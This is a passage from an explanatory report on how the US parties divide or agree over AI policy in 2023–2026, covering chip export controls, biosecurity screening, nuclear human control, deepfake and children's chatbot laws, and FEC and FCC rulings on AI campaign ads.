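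The split between Congress and the White House isn't complete, though. Republican leaders decide what reaches the House floor, which is why the Foundation for American Innovation addressed its letter to Speaker Mike Johnson and Majority Leader Steve Scalise. The two sides also share some assumptions. Defenders of chip sales argue that keeping China dependent on American technology is better than pushing it to develop its own. A draft of the U.S. Congress' *SCALE Act* (2026), another bill to limit chip exports, lists among its aims that foreign adversaries "remain reliant" on American and allied supply chains.

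By 2026 the USCC had also moved a little toward the administration. Exporters seeking case-by-case licenses must already certify that a sale won't delay orders from American customers, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The USCC's 2026 recommendation would write a similar requirement into law and extend it to scarce inputs such as high-bandwidth memory. Exporters could meet that requirement more easily than they could get a license under a policy of denial.

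Both parties support the controls, but they may not work. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* lists smuggling, uneven enforcement by allies and lost business for American firms among the reasons for doubt. Luong argues in *Two Loops* that the controls mostly affect the training of frontier models. China could still gain an advantage by running cheaper open models in its factories and collecting the data they produce, which chip limits would do little to stop.

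The dispute intensified in the fall of 2026, after reports that US officials suspected a person close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, of being a Chinese intelligence asset. Huang disputes this. Members of both parties criticized the administration's handling of chip sales and began pushing for stricter controls in the year-end defense bill, according to Lau and colleagues. On November 16 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule covering chips in data centers that supply substantial computing power to Chinese companies.

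In early December, lawmakers were still weighing which chip controls to put in the annual defense bill. The bill suits these controls because Congress passes one every year, and because Trump could veto the chip provisions only by vetoing everything else in it. But negotiators can remove a provision in private even when both parties have supported it in public, as they did with the GAIN AI Act.

### Biological weapons

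The USCC has treated biology mainly as an industry in which China might overtake the United States. In 2024 its members asked Congress to consider requiring approval for Chinese involvement in biotechnology companies operating in the United States, and in 2025 they wanted loans, purchasing commitments and measurement standards for American biotechnology. They said they were worried about dependence on China for new medicines, equipment and materials.

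The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology had a broader mandate. Each party's leaders in Congress appointed half of its twelve members, and Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, chaired it. In its April 2025 report, *Charting the Future of Biotechnology*, the commission warned that China was close to dominating the field and asked for at least $15 billion over five years. It mostly treated AI as a way to speed up biology, and wanted the government to collect biological data in a form suitable for training AI models. It also accepted that adversaries could misuse the technology, but most of its remedy, as with AGI, was for the United States to develop the technology first.

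Proposals to screen orders for synthetic DNA address a different worry, that a customer from any country could use the DNA to make a pathogen or toxin. Laboratories can order DNA by sending the sequence they want to a manufacturer. The manufacturer can compare the sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and check that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. AI makes the first check harder, because design tools can suggest proteins that may work like a known toxin but have an unfamiliar sequence. AI could also help someone with little training plan the order.

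Presidents of both parties have supported screening orders for synthetic DNA. Biden's 2023 order on AI led to a policy that federally funded researchers should buy synthetic DNA from companies that screen. Trump revoked that order, but in May 2025 he told officials to revise or replace the screening policy, and his AI Action Plan that July called for federally funded institutions to use suppliers with strong screening. A private customer could still look for a supplier that doesn't screen.

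Bills in Congress would close that gap by putting the duty on suppliers. Two Democrats, Senator Ed Markey and Representative Anna Eshoo, proposed mandatory screening in 2023. In January 2026 Tom Cotton, a very conservative Republican from Arkansas, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat from Minnesota, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which would have the Commerce Department write screening rules for the whole industry. Mandatory screening then had sponsors from both parties, and the White House was not clearly opposed to it, as it was on chips.

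### Nuclear launch decisions

In April 2023, Markey, fellow Democrats Ted Lieu and Don Beyer, and Republican Ken Buck proposed barring federal money for any AI system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control. The bill did not pass, but a milder version became law in December 2024 as section 1638 of the annual defense act. The section says that the government's use of AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

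This is a statement of policy and omits the original bill's funding ban. It changed little for the Pentagon, which had already committed to human control of such decisions in 2022. Here lawmakers treated AI itself as the danger, whichever country owned it. Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, had agreed on the same principle a month earlier.

The vote on the defense act is a very poor measure of that agreement, because members voted on the whole bill and not separately on its small provision about human control of nuclear weapons. The House passed the act 281–140, with support from 200 of the 216 Republicans who voted but only 81 of the 205 Democrats. That 53-point party gap is large enough to count as polarized, but many of the Democrats objected to a ban on some transgender care for service members' children, not to the nuclear provision. The Senate passed the act 85–14.

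### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Human control became a more partisan issue once an AI company and the president took opposite sides. In early 2026 Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused to accept limits beyond those already in law and labeled the company a supply-chain risk. Trump attacked the company as left-wing and ordered federal agencies to stop using its products.

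Democrats in Congress mostly criticized the Pentagon. Republicans were less united. Roger Wicker and Jack Reed, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, joined Republican Mitch McConnell and Democrat Chris Coons in privately urging both sides to settle. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, complained that the Pentagon was conducting the dispute in public. These Republicans objected to how the Pentagon was treating a supplier, but that doesn't mean they wanted Anthropic's limits.

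In March Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, proposed putting limits of that kind into law. Her bill would have required human authorization before an autonomous weapon kills, barred the Pentagon from using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, and kept AI from launching nuclear weapons. Members of both parties had endorsed a version of the nuclear limit in 2024. Trump's attack on Anthropic gave Republicans a reason to avoid the other two, but without a recorded vote it is hard to tell loyalty to the president from a sincere belief that a supplier shouldn't set terms for the military.

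## Sexual deepfakes and chatbots used by children

The parties' agreement on AI is easiest to document for sexual deepfakes. The Take It Down Act, the 2025 law against publishing intimate images without consent, passed the Senate without objection and then the House 409–2 that April. Members of both parties have since tried to build on it with bills that would let victims sue and bills on chatbots that act as children's friends or romantic partners. Some of those bills have passed unanimously, but only in the Senate or in committee.

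### What the Take It Down Act does

The U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) covers both real intimate images and "digital forgeries", which are images that someone has made or altered with AI or other software and that a reasonable person could not tell from real ones. To convict someone of publishing a forgery of an adult, prosecutors must prove that:

- the publisher acted knowingly, and the person depicted had not consented;
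- that person had not voluntarily exposed what the image shows in a public or commercial setting;
- the image is not a matter of public concern;
- the publisher meant to cause harm, or the publication did cause it. Psychological, financial and reputational harm all count.

If the person depicted is under 18, prosecutors have to prove that the publisher meant either to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse someone sexually, but they don't need to prove a lack of consent. The maximum sentence is two years for an image of an adult and three for an image of a minor. Threatening to publish a forgery carries up to 18 months, or 30 months if the victim is a minor.

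Making a deepfake of an adult without publishing it or threatening to publish it doesn't break this law. The act doesn't define "publish", and the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) notes that a court might decide the word doesn't cover sending an image to one person in a private message. The act doesn't cover a fake video of a candidate giving a speech, because the video isn't sexual.

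Since May 19, 2026, the act has also required websites and apps to remove such images. The requirement applies to services that are open to the public and mainly carry material posted by users, and to sites that regularly host intimate images published without consent. Email and broadband providers are exempt. The victim or an authorized representative sends the platform a signed request that identifies the image and states in good faith that the victim didn't consent to its publication. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can act against platforms that don't comply, including nonprofits, which are usually outside its jurisdiction.

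The drafting may have left a gap in this duty. The criminal provisions treat "intimate visual depictions" and "digital forgeries" separately, but the removal provisions mention only intimate visual depictions, so a platform could argue that it doesn't have to remove deepfakes at all. The likely answer, as the Congressional Research Service explains, is that the act defines a forgery as a kind of intimate visual depiction. That reading seems more natural, and it fits the sponsors' stated purpose.

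### Supporters and opponents

Republican Ted Cruz of Texas wrote the bill and led it with Democrat Amy Klobuchar, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *TAKE IT DOWN Act Passes the House, Heads to President Trump’s Desk*. Republican Maria Elvira Salazar of Florida and Democrat Madeleine Dean of Pennsylvania led the House version. Speaker Mike Johnson, Majority Leader Steve Scalise, House Energy and Commerce Committee chair Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, and first lady Melania Trump all publicly backed it.

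Her support was a strong signal to Republicans to back the bill, but it can't fully explain the agreement between the parties. Cruz and Klobuchar first introduced the bill in 2024, and the Senate passed it that December, while Biden was still president. Democrats kept supporting it after the Trumps adopted it.

The Senate passed the final version by unanimous consent in February 2025. The only two House members to vote against it were Republicans, Thomas Massie of Kentucky and Eric Burlison of Missouri, so the gap between the parties' support in the House was about one percentage point. Massie called the bill "a slippery slope, ripe for abuse, with unintended consequences", according to NewsNation's *Bill criminalizing deepfake revenge porn passes House, heads to Trump’s desk*.

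The act Massie opposed had more critics outside Congress. Reason's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act's Good Intentions* lists among them the ACLU, the online civil liberties group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), and The Future of Free Speech. Critics of the removal duty argued that people could use it to get lawful images taken down, and that the users who had posted them would be unable to challenge the decision.

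The act does give platforms a reason to remove images when in doubt. A platform faces no liability if it takes down a lawful image in good faith, but it risks an FTC case if it leaves an unlawful one up, and it has only two days to decide. Trump gave the critics an example in March 2025, when he told Congress that he would use the law for himself, saying nobody was treated worse online.

Cruz's defense was that quick removal spares victims "from repeated trauma". This is a good argument for a short deadline, but it doesn't address requests to remove images that aren't abusive. The signed statement should deter some of these requests, though the act sets no separate penalty for a false statement.

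Critics of the act's approach often agreed that sexual deepfakes are harmful. Public Knowledge, another digital rights group, welcomed action by Congress but warned about the act's effects on privacy and free speech. The act's criminal provisions have stronger legal support than its removal duty. The highest courts of six states, including Republican-led Texas and Democratic-led Illinois, have upheld similar criminal laws against free speech challenges, but those laws had no comparable removal duty.

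The technology industry offered little opposition to the Take It Down Act. Privacy Daily's *House Passes Take It Down Act on Near-Unanimous Vote Despite Privacy Concerns* (2025) reports that two trade groups, NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, had taken no public position when the House voted. Companies have resisted later bills on children's safety much more strongly.

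### The bill on victims' lawsuits

Under the Take It Down Act, victims have to rely on a prosecutor to get the publisher punished. The DEFIANCE Act would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue in federal court anyone who knowingly made the image without their consent, shared it, or asked for it and received it. Victims would have ten years to sue, and damages would be $150,000, or $250,000 if the deepfake was tied to sexual assault, stalking or harassment, according to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)*. Congress created a similar right for real intimate images in 2022 but didn't say whether it extends to deepfakes.

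The Senate passed the bill without objection in 2024 and again on January 13, 2026. New York Democrat Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Florida Republican Laurel Lee lead the bill in the House, where it has nearly 60 cosponsors from both parties. The House has not voted on it.

Four people working on the bill told Politico that Republican leaders were holding it back to deny Ocasio-Cortez a victory before a possible 2028 presidential run, according to Raw Story's *Terrified GOP scuttles 'splashy' bill to stop foe* (2026). Jim Jordan, the Ohio Republican who chairs the House Judiciary Committee, called the bill "very important" but gave no date for considering it. Lee spoke of "growing concern" about the delay. Ocasio-Cortez has publicly made the same accusation, according to DeFrank's *AOC Says Bipartisan Bill Against Sexual Predators Is Frozen in Congress* (2026).

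The four sources are anonymous and want the bill to pass, so their account isn't conclusive. But the bill's contents offer no obvious alternative explanation. Republican senators let it through twice, and digital rights groups support it. Fight for the Future's *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!* praises it for protecting victims without encouraging censorship, since it targets the people who make and spread the images and gives platforms no new duty to remove posts. If Ocasio-Cortez is right, the bill was stopped because one sponsor's name was on it, though neither party opposed it on its merits.

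The media personality Paris Hilton, who says more than 100,000 sexual deepfakes of her exist online, returned to the Capitol on November 17, 2026 to ask for a House vote on the bill, according to CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026). If the bill isn't law when this Congress ends, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in January. By then Democrats will control the House schedule, and denying Ocasio-Cortez a victory will presumably matter less.

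### Companion chatbots

Lawmakers usually use the term "AI companions" for chatbots that imitate a friend, a romantic partner or a therapist. Much of the evidence that has influenced Congress comes from bereaved parents. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, describes a girl in Colorado who began using AI chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year. Cases like this are a reason to investigate and perhaps act, but they can't establish how often chatbots contribute to a child's death.

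The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the GUARD Act on April 30, 2026, by a vote of 22–0, according to Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school. Parents of children who had died or harmed themselves attended. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, had introduced the bill the previous October. It would ban AI companions for minors and require every chatbot to disclose that it is not a human or a licensed professional. Companies would face criminal penalties if their chatbots engaged in sexually explicit conduct with minors or urged them to harm themselves or others, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from Hawley's office.

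The party gap was zero, though among only 22 senators. Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican and another lead sponsor, then urged the leaders of both parties to bring the bill to the Senate floor.

Other senators soon offered alternatives. John Curtis, a Utah Republican, and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, proposed the SAFE KIDS Act in June, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). In July, Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, and Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, introduced a bill on companion chatbots, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026). The House included some weaker chatbot rules in the KIDS Act, a larger package on children's online safety.

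| Bill | Lead sponsors | Approach to chatbots | Progress in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | No AI companions for minors; age checks for all users; criminal penalties | Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 22–0 in April |
| SAFE KIDS Act | Curtis (R), Schiff (D) | Federal rules on child safety, privacy and parental control | Introduced in June |
| Kim–Husted bill | Kim (D), Husted (R) | Parental safeguards; no encouragement of self-harm and no romantic interaction with children | Introduced in July |
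| KIDS Act | Guthrie (R), Pallone (D) | Disclosure that the user is talking to AI; parental controls | House passed it 267–117 in June |

Each of these bills has a Republican and a Democratic backer, so the choice between a ban and parental controls doesn't follow party lines. Hawley, one of the Senate's more conservative members, wants the strictest rules, while Curtis, a fellow Republican, would leave more to parents.

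The GUARD Act's age checks are harder to defend than its aims. To keep minors away from AI companions, a company has to learn which users are minors, so adults have to prove their age too. The EFF's Joe Mullin made a similar argument about the KIDS Act, which doesn't explicitly require age checks for chatbots or social media. Mullin expects platforms to rely on driver's licenses, passports, facial scans or guesses based on users' online activity, because they risk lawsuits if they take users at their word. Civil liberties and privacy groups also called the GUARD Act's language too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*.

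Alex Ambrose of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation objects to both bans and age checks. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) argues that lawmakers are copying measures that didn't work for social media, and that bans would cut children off from useful tools. Ambrose prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms.

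Hawley answered mainly with the families' testimony, telling the committee "This has got to stop". That testimony supports action on companion chatbots more strongly than it supports making every adult who uses a chatbot prove their age.

### State laws

Republican-led and Democratic-led states began regulating chatbots at about the same time. In 2025 Utah required chatbots that offer mental health support to disclose that they aren't human, and barred their suppliers from selling users' health information. Texas prohibited AI systems intended to encourage self-harm, as well as systems built solely to produce child sexual abuse material. New York required companion chatbots to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts by referring users to crisis services. Republican governors signed the Utah and Texas laws, and a Democratic governor signed New York's.

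California went further that October with a law requiring operators of companion chatbots to have suicide prevention protocols and remind minors to take breaks. The state senate passed it 33–3. Democrats held 30 of the 40 seats, so at least three Republicans voted for it.

On the same day, the Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill that would have barred minors from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom feared that the bill would amount to a complete ban. He was more cautious about restricting minors' use of chatbots than Hawley or California's Democratic legislators.

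Newsom signed 13 more child safety bills in September 2026, according to the *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). One of them, Adam's Law, makes companies that run companion chatbots have a plan for users in crisis, offer parents controls, and let outsiders audit how safe the chatbots are for children. Another bars social media platforms from giving users under 16 autoplay, personalized feeds and other features that the bill classes as addictive.

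The laws differ a good deal in what a company must do. The Texas prohibition depends on intent, so it doesn't reach a company whose chatbot harms a child by accident. Adam's Law imposes duties regardless of intent, but so does the law in Utah, a Republican state, so the difference doesn't follow party lines.

By Ambrose's count, state legislators had introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills by August 2026. According to Jones (2026), in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*, the Computer & Communications Industry Association found interest in AI regulation from both parties and complained that companies face conflicting definitions and obligations. McQue found that companies were also helping to write the rules in ways that would exempt some of their main products. A chatbot law with votes from both parties may therefore be easy to pass partly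 because it doesn't cover much.

### The duty of care

The most persistent disagreement in Congress is over the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), which mainly concerns social media. The bill would give platforms a "duty of care", a legal obligation to prevent certain harms to minors, including eating disorders, compulsive use, depression and anxiety. The Senate passed a version 91–3 in 2024, but the House never voted on it. Johnson and Scalise opposed the bill, with Johnson citing free speech. Both leaders backed the Take It Down Act a few months later.

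The difference between the bills helps explain why. A moderator with an intimate image and a complaint from the person in it can make a fairly specific decision. It's much harder to say which posts cause anxiety, and a platform that could be sued over the answer might remove lawful discussion of a painful subject. Critics of the duty of care make this argument, which appeals both to conservatives who distrust moderators and to civil liberties groups.

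Guthrie tried to avoid the problem in the KIDS Act. The bill would require platforms to have "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" for a shorter list of harms, such as threats of violence, sexual exploitation, drugs and gambling, according to Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026). Guthrie's committee approved the bill on a party-line vote in March 2026. Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the committee's senior Democrat, then negotiated a compromise that gave minors more privacy protection and narrowed the preemption.

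The House passed the compromise 267–117 under suspension of the rules, 11 votes more than it needed. Republicans had won 220 seats in 2024, so at least 47 Democrats must have voted for it. The total doesn't show whether most Democrats did, so the vote is much weaker evidence of agreement between the parties than the vote on the Take It Down Act.

Preemption of state laws remained in dispute even after the compromise. Pallone said that the bill was "a floor, not the ceiling" and that states could still pass stronger laws, including laws with a duty of care. But 44 attorneys general from both parties warned that the bill could limit their power to enforce such laws. Ocasio-Cortez cited their warning when she voted no, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). The compromise did not preempt state AI laws, and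 even Trump's December 2025 order calling for such preemption made an exception for child safety.

Free speech groups also disliked the House bill. In Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026), Carolyn Iodice of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression argued that the government can pursue people who use a service to do harm but can't redesign the service itself. Mary Graw Leary, a law professor at Catholic University, thought the bill was too weak because it would help companies argue that they have no duty to design their products safely.

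KOSA's supporters in the Senate agreed with Leary. Its sponsor, Tennessee Republican Marsha Blackburn, said that without a duty of care, companies would keep putting profit before children's safety. Blumenthal called the House version "dead in the Senate". Hagen (2026) reports in *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act* that the Senate Commerce Committee approved KOSA unanimously on August 5, 2026. It was one of four bills the committee advanced that day to protect children from addictive design and AI chatbots.

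The main dispute was therefore between the two chambers, and a Republican and a Democrat led each side. Shortly before the October recess, Blumenthal asked for unanimous consent to pass KOSA, but Rand Paul, who had also stopped the kill-switch bill, objected. By then members of both chambers were calling the duty of care a red line, according to Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026).

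Some members hoped for a combined package after the midterms. Republican Erin Houchin of Indiana and Democrat Jake Auchincloss of Massachusetts wanted it to include a minimum age of 16 for social media accounts. Blackburn had been working with the White House on a different package that would combine KOSA with age verification and preemption of some state AI laws. That package would bring back a version of the problem Pallone had just negotiated out of the House bill.

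## Deepfakes in election campaigns

Software that makes sexual deepfakes can also make a video of a candidate saying something they never said. Congress passed the Take It Down Act almost unanimously, but it has passed no law on deepfakes in campaign ads. The two federal agencies that took up the question each split along party lines once, and neither adopted a new binding rule for these ads. State legislatures, including Republican-controlled ones, have been much more willing to act, though federal judges have blocked some of their laws.

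### The Federal Election Commission

The Federal Election Commission (FEC) enforces the law on money in federal campaigns. It has six seats, no party can hold more than three, and a new rule or an enforcement action takes four votes. With all six members in place, either party can block the other, which favors whoever opposes a new rule. Like the USCC, the FEC is evenly divided, but its decisions can bind campaigns, while the USCC only advises Congress.

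In 2023 Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, asked the FEC to regulate deceptive AI content in campaign ads. On June 22 the commissioners tied 3–3 on whether to invite public comments on the idea. Republicans Allen Dickerson, Sean Cooksey and James "Trey" Trainor voted no, according to The Hill's *How an FEC deadlock is deterring a push to regulate AI*. Dickerson said the law let the FEC police only two kinds of fraud, campaigns pretending to be their opponents' and people raising money by falsely claiming to work for a candidate, but he supported asking Congress for wider powers. *FEC says it doesn't have authority to regulate AI content* (Gersony, 2023) reports that one of the three Democrats also doubted the FEC had the authority, so the party-line vote slightly overstates the disagreement.

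Public Citizen filed a second petition in July, naming the regulation it wanted the FEC to amend. Fifty members of Congress urged the FEC to consider it, and on August 10 the commissioners voted 6–0 to invite comments, as Roll Call's *Effort to regulate ‘deepfake’ political ads moves forward* (2023) reports. The FEC received more than 2,000 comments.

The legal dispute was about what a deepfake misrepresents. *Concurring Statement of Chairman Sean J. Cooksey* cites a 2000 case in which a Republican campaign in California mailed an attack on its Democratic opponent under the letterhead of the county's Democrats. The FEC pursued that campaign because the letter misled readers about who had sent it. If a campaign puts its own name on a fake video of its opponent, viewers know who is responsible for the ad, even though the opponent's words are invented. Cooksey considered such an ad closer to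 defamation, which is a matter for state courts.

Public Citizen thought the existing law covered such videos and wanted a rule to confirm it. The rule it proposed would have allowed videos clearly labeled as AI-generated. But Public Citizen conceded that the rule would not cover outside groups, because the relevant part of the law applies only to candidates and their agents.

Cooksey also argued that the FEC lacked technical expertise, that a rule could violate free speech, and that there was little evidence to base one on. Campaigns had barely used AI, and he called the concerns "for the most part, theoretical". That reasonably described federal campaigns in 2024 but was out of date by 2026.

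On September 19, 2024, the Federal Election Commission (FEC) refused to write a binding rule on AI. *FEC Issues No New Rulemaking in the use of AI*, from AAPC, the trade association for political consultants, reports that commissioners first voted 3–1 against a rulemaking, with two abstentions. They then voted 5–1 to close the petition and adopt an interpretive rule, which is nonbinding guidance. Under that guidance, the ban on fraudulent misrepresentation is "technology neutral" and so already covers AI.

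Two Democrats and two Republicans had jointly proposed this text in *REG 2023-02 (Artificial Intelligence in Campaign Ads)* (Broussard, Dickerson and colleagues, 2024). The commission had three members from each party, so the 5–1 vote means that at least two from each side agreed. *Statement of Commissioners Dara Lindenbaum and Shana M. Broussard on Interpretive Rule*, from the two Democratic sponsors, called it an "important and bipartisan step" that gave campaigns clarity before the election. But the commissioners could agree on it partly because it did not settle the hardest question, whether a deepfake attack ad that names its real sponsor breaks the law. Public Citizen's *FEC's Spineless 'Compromise' Proposal Leaves U.S. Elections Vulnerable* accused them of preparing to "punt".

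The Federal Election Commission (FEC) planned to settle questions about deepfakes case by case, but it soon lost the quorum it needs to decide cases. *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that two Republicans resigned and Trump fired Ellen Weintraub, a Democrat, leaving the FEC without the required four members from the spring of 2025. Commissioner Trainor left a few months later to run for Congress. In July 2026, Republican Mike Lawler and Democrat Josh Gottheimer asked the FEC for help with AI, but *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator* (CBS News, 2026) describes the agency as unable to enforce the law.

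By early December the FEC's two remaining commissioners, both Democrats, faced a backlog of more than 300 cases. On December 1 the Senate Rules Committee approved two Republican nominees on a party-line vote, as Greenwood (2026) reports in *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*. If the full Senate confirms them, the FEC will have four members, so any one of them will be able to block a decision.

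### Congress and the broadcasting regulator

In May 2024 the Senate Rules Committee approved three bills led by its Democratic chair, Amy Klobuchar, but none became law. One would have banned deceptive AI-generated audio and images of federal candidates, and another would have required labels on political ads made largely with AI. The third would have provided voluntary guidelines to help election officials deal with AI. The committee approved the guidelines 11–0 and each of the other bills 9–2. The nine yes votes probably all came from Democrats, who held nine seats on the committee, although Republicans outside it, including Josh Hawley, had cosponsored the ban. Deb Fischer of Nebraska, the committee's senior Republican, objected that the two stricter bills would restrict political speech and thought the states should take the lead.

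In January 2024 thousands of New Hampshire voters received calls in which an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. A consultant working for one of Biden's Democratic rivals had commissioned the calls. The next month the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telephone calls, ruled unanimously that existing limits on robocalls cover AI voices. The FCC has five members, usually three from the president's party.

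The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) split 3–2 along party lines in July 2024, when its Democratic majority proposed making radio and television stations disclose AI content in political ads. Brendan Carr, one of the two Republicans, objected that the FCC lacked the authority and was changing the rules shortly before an election. He also argued that labeling only broadcast ads would confuse voters, who would see the same ads online without labels. The FCC never adopted the proposal, and Carr became chair when Trump returned to office.

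| Date | Body | Proposal | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | FEC | Invite comments on the first petition | 3–3, failed |
| August 2023 | FEC | Invite comments on the second petition | 6–0 |
| February 2024 | FCC | Apply robocall limits to AI voices | Unanimous |
| May 2024 | Senate Rules Committee | Voluntary guidelines for election officials | 11–0 |
| May 2024 | Senate Rules Committee | Ban on deceptive deepfakes of federal candidates | 9–2 |
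| May 2024 | Senate Rules Committee | Labels on political ads made largely with AI | 9–2 |
| July 2024 | FCC | First step toward disclosure in radio and television ads | 3–2 |
| September 2024 | FEC | Close the petition and confirm that existing law covers AI | 5–1 |

Members of both parties agreed on measures to gather comments, give advice, or apply existing law to AI, except in the first FEC vote. They divided over every proposal to ban or label campaign ads.

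### State laws

About 31 states regulate political deepfakes, and at least 28 of them require disclosure, according to *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats* (Walker, 2026). Too many states have these laws for all of them to be Democratic. For example, Texas, where Republicans control the legislature, passed one of the first bans in 2019.

In 2024 both chambers of Arizona's legislature unanimously passed a deepfake bill by Alexander Kolodin, a Republican, and Katie Hobbs, the Democratic governor, signed it. The law lets a candidate ask a court to declare that a video is fake, but the candidate can rarely get an order to take it down.

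A stronger proposal in Texas divided Republicans. In 2025 the state House voted 102–40 for a bill by former speaker Dade Phelan, a Republican, to require labels on political ads with altered images, audio or video. Democrats held 62 of the 150 seats, so at least 40 Republicans voted for it. The bill didn't become law.

### Free speech in the courts

Under the First Amendment, a law that restricts speech because of its content usually has to serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. California's AB 2839, which Gavin Newsom signed in September 2024, failed the second part of that test. The law let people sue over materially deceptive AI content about elections and required labels on parodies. Its challengers included Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody ad that imitated Kamala Harris's voice, and the satirical website The Babylon Bee.

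Judge John Mendez suspended most of the law within weeks, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel", according to the Associated Press (2024). He struck it down in August 2025, though he agreed with its supporters about the danger. He accepted that California had a compelling interest in honest elections, but found that the law both censored speech and forced people to speak, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They ‘Kill the Joke’* (2025).

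Earlier that month Mendez also ruled against AB 2655, which would have made large platforms remove election deepfakes that users reported. That decision is weaker evidence about free speech because it rested on the federal law that shields platforms from liability for users' posts. Legal Newsline notes that the ruling did not address the First Amendment arguments and covered only two platforms, X and Rumble.

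Montana's Republican legislature passed a narrower law than AB 2839, requiring a disclaimer on negative political ads with AI-generated content (MediaPost, *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules*, 2026). In September 2026, Judge Susan Watters barred the state from enforcing it against a former legislator and a political committee during that year's election (Lutey, *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law*, 2026). The ruling is preliminary, but it suggests that a labeling requirement can fail in court too. Montana's law was easier to challenge than most because it covered only negative ads.

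Not every challenge has succeeded. In 2025 federal courts declined to suspend Minnesota's ban on election deepfakes, mainly because one challenger's labeled parodies weren't covered by the law and the other challenger, a Republican legislator, had waited too long to sue. The rulings didn't settle whether the ban is constitutional.

### From 2024 to 2026

Deepfakes had much less effect on the 2024 campaign than many people had feared. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, examined 78 uses of AI in elections around the world that year and found that half weren't meant to deceive. Most of the deceptive content could have been made cheaply without AI.

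American campaigns used AI much more in 2026 than in 2024. The Wesleyan Media Project, a group of academics who track political advertising, identified less than $50,000 of spending on AI-generated ads in the 2024 campaign. *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that by mid-October 2026 the group had found 220 such ads and more than $137 million in spending. Republican advertisers paid for 81% of the ads and Democrats for 12%. Only 27% carried a disclaimer about AI. After the election, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) put the total at $187 million and the share of ads from Republican-affiliated groups at 90%.

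These counts cover ads made or enhanced with AI, many of which deceived nobody. Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) explains that the researchers find the ads through news reports, disclaimers and their own viewing. This method misses ads in which AI is hard to spot. If Democrats used AI less visibly, the counts would exaggerate the difference between the parties. Correcting for this probably wouldn't reverse a ratio of nearly seven to one, and a survey of political consultants also found more daily AI use among Republicans.

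Some ads were clearly deepfakes. Derrick Van Orden, a Wisconsin Republican, posted a video in which his Democratic opponent, Rebecca Cooke, seemed to say she wanted to "take advantage of as much corruption as possible". When Cooke's lawyers told him to stop, he replied with an AI-generated duck yelling "cease and desist". In Texas, Ken Paxton, the Republican nominee for the Senate, mixed real and inaccurate statements by his opponent, James Talarico. Republicans were sometimes targets too. An ad in Louisiana's Republican Senate primary showed one of the candidates busing undocumented immigrants to the polls.

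It is much less clear whether any of this changed votes, and the spending figures can't show how many people the ads persuaded. Cailin O'Connor of the University of California, Irvine, who studies how people form beliefs, told Axios that such ads can work even when viewers know they're fake. That is a good reason to doubt that labels are enough.

### Harm, speech or advantage

Republican and Democratic voters don't seem to disagree much about the harm. In an October 2026 survey by the consultants' foundation, 95% of likely voters said it was unacceptable for a campaign to make a fake video of an opponent saying something. If Republicans were about a third of the sample, at least 85% of them must have agreed, even if the other 5% of voters were all Republicans. Cooksey doubted the scale of the harm in 2024, but Fischer and Carr mostly objected to the remedies.

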